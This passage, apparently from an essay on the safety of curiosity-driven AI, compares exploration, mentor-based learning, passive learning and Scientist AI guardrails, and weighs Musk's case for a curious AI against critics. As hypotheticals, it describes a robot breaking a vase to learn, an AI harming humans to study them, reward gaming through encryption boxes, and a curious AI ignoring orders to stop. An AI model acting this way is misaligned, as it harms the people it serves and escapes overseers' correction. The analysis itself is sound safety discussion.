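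If the rule is to ask the mentor, the result depends on what the mentor knows. Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to press this button or never press it. One step under the owner's control would then give 1 bit about the owner and, half the time, 1.36 bits about the button, for an average of 1.68 bits. In a simplified one-step version of Mentee's rule, with η at 0.1 as in the grid test, the robot would hand control to the owner with a probability of about 17% at each step. If the owner knows about the valve and leaves the button alone, the robot learns that the owner doesn't press it, but not why. Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so the robot doesn't treat the owner's reluctance as evidence of danger.

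Between requests, the robot acts on its own estimates. If the heater is worth 1 and a flood costs 100, pressing has an expected value of 0.4 − 10 = −9.6, so the robot doesn't press the button. If it had wrongly put the chance of a flood at 0.1%, it would calculate an expected value of about 0.3 and might press without asking.

### Curiosity that competes with other aims

These experiments stop when the learning phase ends, unless engineers keep the exploration policy, leave curiosity in the reward, or let the agent learn a preference for exploring. An agent whose drive to explore persists has to weigh gaining information against everything else it values.

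Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for putting a vase safely on a shelf, and each bit of information is worth 0.2. It knows how vases break but has no idea how the owner would react to a broken one. If it expects to gain 6 bits by dropping the vase and watching, the information is worth 1.2, which exceeds the reward for the task, so it drops the vase. Reducing the weight on curiosity makes such cases rarer, but a large enough discovery can still outweigh the task. Because the owner is one of the least predictable things in the home, a curious robot would also attend closely to the owner, without necessarily caring about the owner's wellbeing.

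A robot that sought information only to help its owner would not have this conflict. It might study the owner's habits closely, but only when that helped it serve the owner better. This is a reason to switch the drive off early, if Byrnes is right that engineers could do so.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

Elon Musk thinks a lasting drive of this kind could protect people. When he introduced his company xAI, he described a plan for an artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). Musk argued that such an AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming morality directly, which would require deciding whose morality to use. Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), quotes his explanation at length.

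In February 2026, Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like the existing ones, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. The argument is about marginal information, since the AI would learn almost nothing from one more robot of a familiar type but might learn a lot from humanity. Musk said that these were probabilities and that an AI might not keep to its mission.

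Patel asked why humans would be the most interesting arrangement of their atoms, when an AI could turn them into something more interesting. Musk replied that variety matters as well as numbers, and described the goal as increasing the scope and scale of consciousness. That is a reason to have many kinds of mind, but not a reason to include humans in particular. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi interprets Musk as being content with a future without humans as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

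Musk returned to the idea in October 2026, in the first episode of the biographer Walter Isaacson's podcast The Builders. According to TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of selected passages, he said that a curious AI would be willing to support humans to see what they eventually become. Later, he said that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them at all, and compared people to chimpanzees in the jungle, which humans mostly leave alone. He also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

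These remarks are compatible only if being interesting is enough to keep humans safe, even when no one cares about them. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) summarises Musk's position as the view that the AI regards human civilisation as a high-value sample of evolution. But people treat samples in many ways, and human curiosity has not always benefited chimpanzees.

### Replies to the case for curiosity

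Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. He also gives several reasons why an AI that finds humans interesting might not keep them safe. It might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might study a few thousand people closely, then run simulations that need few resources instead of keeping the rest of humanity. Once it understood human flourishing, it might want to study something else, just as scientists who built colonies of contented rats went back to other experiments.

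Experiments with small agents give the last point some support. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone lost interest in keys once the keys were familiar. The button example also supports it. A far-sighted information-seeker delays an irreversible act while it would still lose information by acting, so curiosity could give an AI a reason to delay destroying humanity. This reason is better than none, but it weakens as the AI learns.

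Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make an objection that requires even fewer assumptions. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This would hold even if humans were very interesting. Musk compares humans with a few more identical robots, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare them with the best use a superintelligence could find for the same matter and energy, which might be a laboratory. Musk's argument fails if a much better use exists.

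Yudkowsky had earlier raised a different objection to Schmidhuber, who proposed at a conference in 2009 that an AI should value compression progress. Such an AI is rewarded for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt very regular data with a secret key and later reveal the key.

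Suppose a box scrambles a million zeros with a 256-bit key and shows the result. The output looks random to the AI and takes about a million bits to store. When the box reveals the key, the AI can replace the record with a few hundred bits: the key, the method and an instruction to write a million zeros. The AI has made almost a million bits of compression progress without learning anything important, and it can do so again by building another box with a new key.

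Objectives that ignore random noise don't necessarily remove this trap, because the data is compressible. An ideal information-seeker with unlimited computing power would gain at most 256 bits, the length of the key, from each box. A real AI can't break the encryption without the key, so it would treat each box as a large discovery. Even the ideal information-seeker could keep collecting 256 bits at a time if it counted each new key as a fact worth knowing.

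Alexander also argues that training could give an AI any of several goals that would pass the same tests of curiosity. If it learned to value certainty about every atom in the solar system, it might prefer an empty solar system. If it learned to value complexity, it might replace humans with random noise. The noise example is the noisy television problem on a larger scale, and information gain as defined avoids it. But he suspects more broadly that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied extremely well by something boring, and the encryption boxes are a good example.

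Nobody has tested these claims on an AI as powerful as the ones they describe. The replies still seem stronger than Musk's original argument, because his argument depends on curiosity leading an AI to treat people in one particular way, and it fails if other treatments would satisfy that curiosity as well or better.

### What passive learning avoids

A passive learner doesn't choose actions during training, so it never presses the button, and the theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter doesn't apply to it. If the recordings include one flood, every robot trained on them can learn from it without causing another.

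Developers can also inspect the data before the model learns from it. They can remove recordings of people misusing the valve, or add some that show why people shouldn't misuse it. A curious agent creates its data by acting, so developers can check the formula in advance but not the experiences it will lead to.

Watching the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 would take one person 500 years at 2,000 hours a year, so developers inspect such datasets with search terms, samples and classifiers. These methods are good at finding what someone thought to look for, such as videos with streamers' faces, but worse at revealing what is missing. For example, footage from 1,000 doorbell cameras might not include a flood, and that gap could matter more than anything the cameras recorded.

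Irreversible accidents are especially likely to be missing from a recorded dataset because they are rare, they can destroy the camera, and robot operators try hard to avoid them. A robot trained on this data picks up the operators' careful habits, along with other aims that shaped the data, but it may not learn the reasons for those habits.

### Risks that remain after passive learning

Copying people is safe only if the robot is in the same situation they were in. Suppose several recordings show an engineer pressing an unlabelled button because she has just disconnected a valve. A model trained to imitate her learns to press the button, and may do so when the valve is still connected. Recordings also include careless and cruel behaviour, which imitation training doesn't by itself filter out.

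Confident errors are harder to prevent because a penalty on uncertainty doesn't catch them, as in the doorbell example. An agent that could experiment would discover such an error, perhaps causing serious damage in the process, while a passive one would keep making it in every home where it works. Self-directed exploration tends to cause accidents during training, when engineers are watching and can limit the damage, whereas passive learning tends to postpone them until the robot is in use, when many copies may have the same error.

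Passive learning is the better choice where one accident would be disastrous and the recordings cover the danger well, which is probably the case for a gas supply. Limited exploration is better where mistakes would do little harm and the robot will meet things that nobody has recorded, as with a kitchen drawer.

Passive learning may also be only the first stage, as it was for Baker and colleagues and for Hansen and Wang. Once the model starts learning by acting, the dangers of exploration return, although by then it has learned more about what to avoid.

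The later stage could also create a drive that the first one lacked. If looking before acting leads to more task reward, training reinforces looking. At first looking is only a means to reward, but the policy might learn a general habit of investigating things, which could persist where it no longer helps. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Hansen and Wang tested for such a habit, so it remains a possibility without direct evidence.

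If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* asks whether an intelligent machine without curiosity would give itself that emotion. An AI can look for information because it expects to use it, and then it gains little from enjoying the search. The argument that it would add curiosity overlooks this option and assumes that an AI must either enjoy discovery or have no interest in anything new. If curiosity returns after passive learning, the later training is therefore a more likely cause than a decision by the AI.

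### Scientist AI and the choice of experiments

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It would have a world model that produces theories to explain its data and a second part that uses these theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. Besides helping researchers, the system could act as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

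If a guardrail estimated a 10% chance that pressing the unlabelled button would cause a flood, it would stop any robot whose owner had set the limit at 1% from pressing it. Estimating the danger is therefore separate from deciding how much of it to accept. But this approach has the same weakness as the uncertainty penalty, because a guardrail trained only on doorbells might estimate the chance of a flood at zero.

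The obvious way to improve the model's estimate is to run an experiment. If scientists choose the experiment, their curiosity, budgets and careers shape what the model learns, as they do for other passive learners. The scientists could instead ask the model which experiment would teach it most. The model could rank the options by expected information gain, the same quantity that a curious agent maximises. The button would then rank first, at 1.36 bits.

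The difference is that listing an experiment doesn't carry it out. A person can read the list, cross out pressing the button, and ask a plumber to trace the pipe instead. This is roughly the reverse of Mentee, which uses information gain to decide when to involve a person and lets the person choose the action. In both designs, a person decides whether to run the experiment.

However, the protection is only as good as that person's judgement. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has about 29 seconds for each. If the laboratory removes the reviewer and sends the top suggestion straight to a robot, the model, the list and the robot together form an information-seeking agent, even though the model alone has no goals. Whether a Scientist AI stays non-agentic therefore depends partly on what people connect it to.

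### What developers can inspect and decide

The routes give developers different things to check.

| Route | What developers can inspect | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed exploration | The reward formula and a record of where the agent has been | Which actions to make impossible and when to stop |
| Exploration through a mentor | How often the agent asks, and in which situations | Who the mentor is and what the mentor needs to know |
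| Passive learning | Sources, filters and known gaps in the recordings | What to add, and how much uncertainty should stop the robot |
| Passive learning, then acting | Behaviour before and after the acting stage | What to reward, and whether to include curiosity |
| Scientist AI | Its probabilities for experiments with known results | Who approves experiments and what its answers can control |

A curious agent's reward formula is the easiest part to inspect, but developers can learn little about safety from it alone. They also need to know what scores highest in the room where the agent will work. Before deploying a robot, they could list the objects it hasn't tried, calculate the reward for each, and check whether any that may be unsafe to try, such as buttons, rank near the top. Ensemble disagreement makes this practical because it can be calculated before the robot acts.

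Developers can usefully check a passive learner by testing its model on objects that are missing from the recordings but whose effects they know. If the model makes a confident but wrong prediction about a disconnected valve, a penalty on uncertainty won't protect the robot from a live one. A mentor needs a similar check, because an owner in that role who has never heard of the valve can't keep the robot away from it.

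Developers can also choose the order of the stages. A robot could learn from recordings first, then explore a room where every mistake is reversible, and ask a mentor about anything irreversible. Before the robot enters a home, developers could remove the curiosity reward and use the closed-box test to check whether the preference has disappeared too.

It also matters how easily developers can reverse a decision to make an AI curious. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that developers can tell an AI that follows orders to become curious and later tell it to stop. If they make curiosity its highest goal from the start, it may have no reason to obey an instruction to stop.
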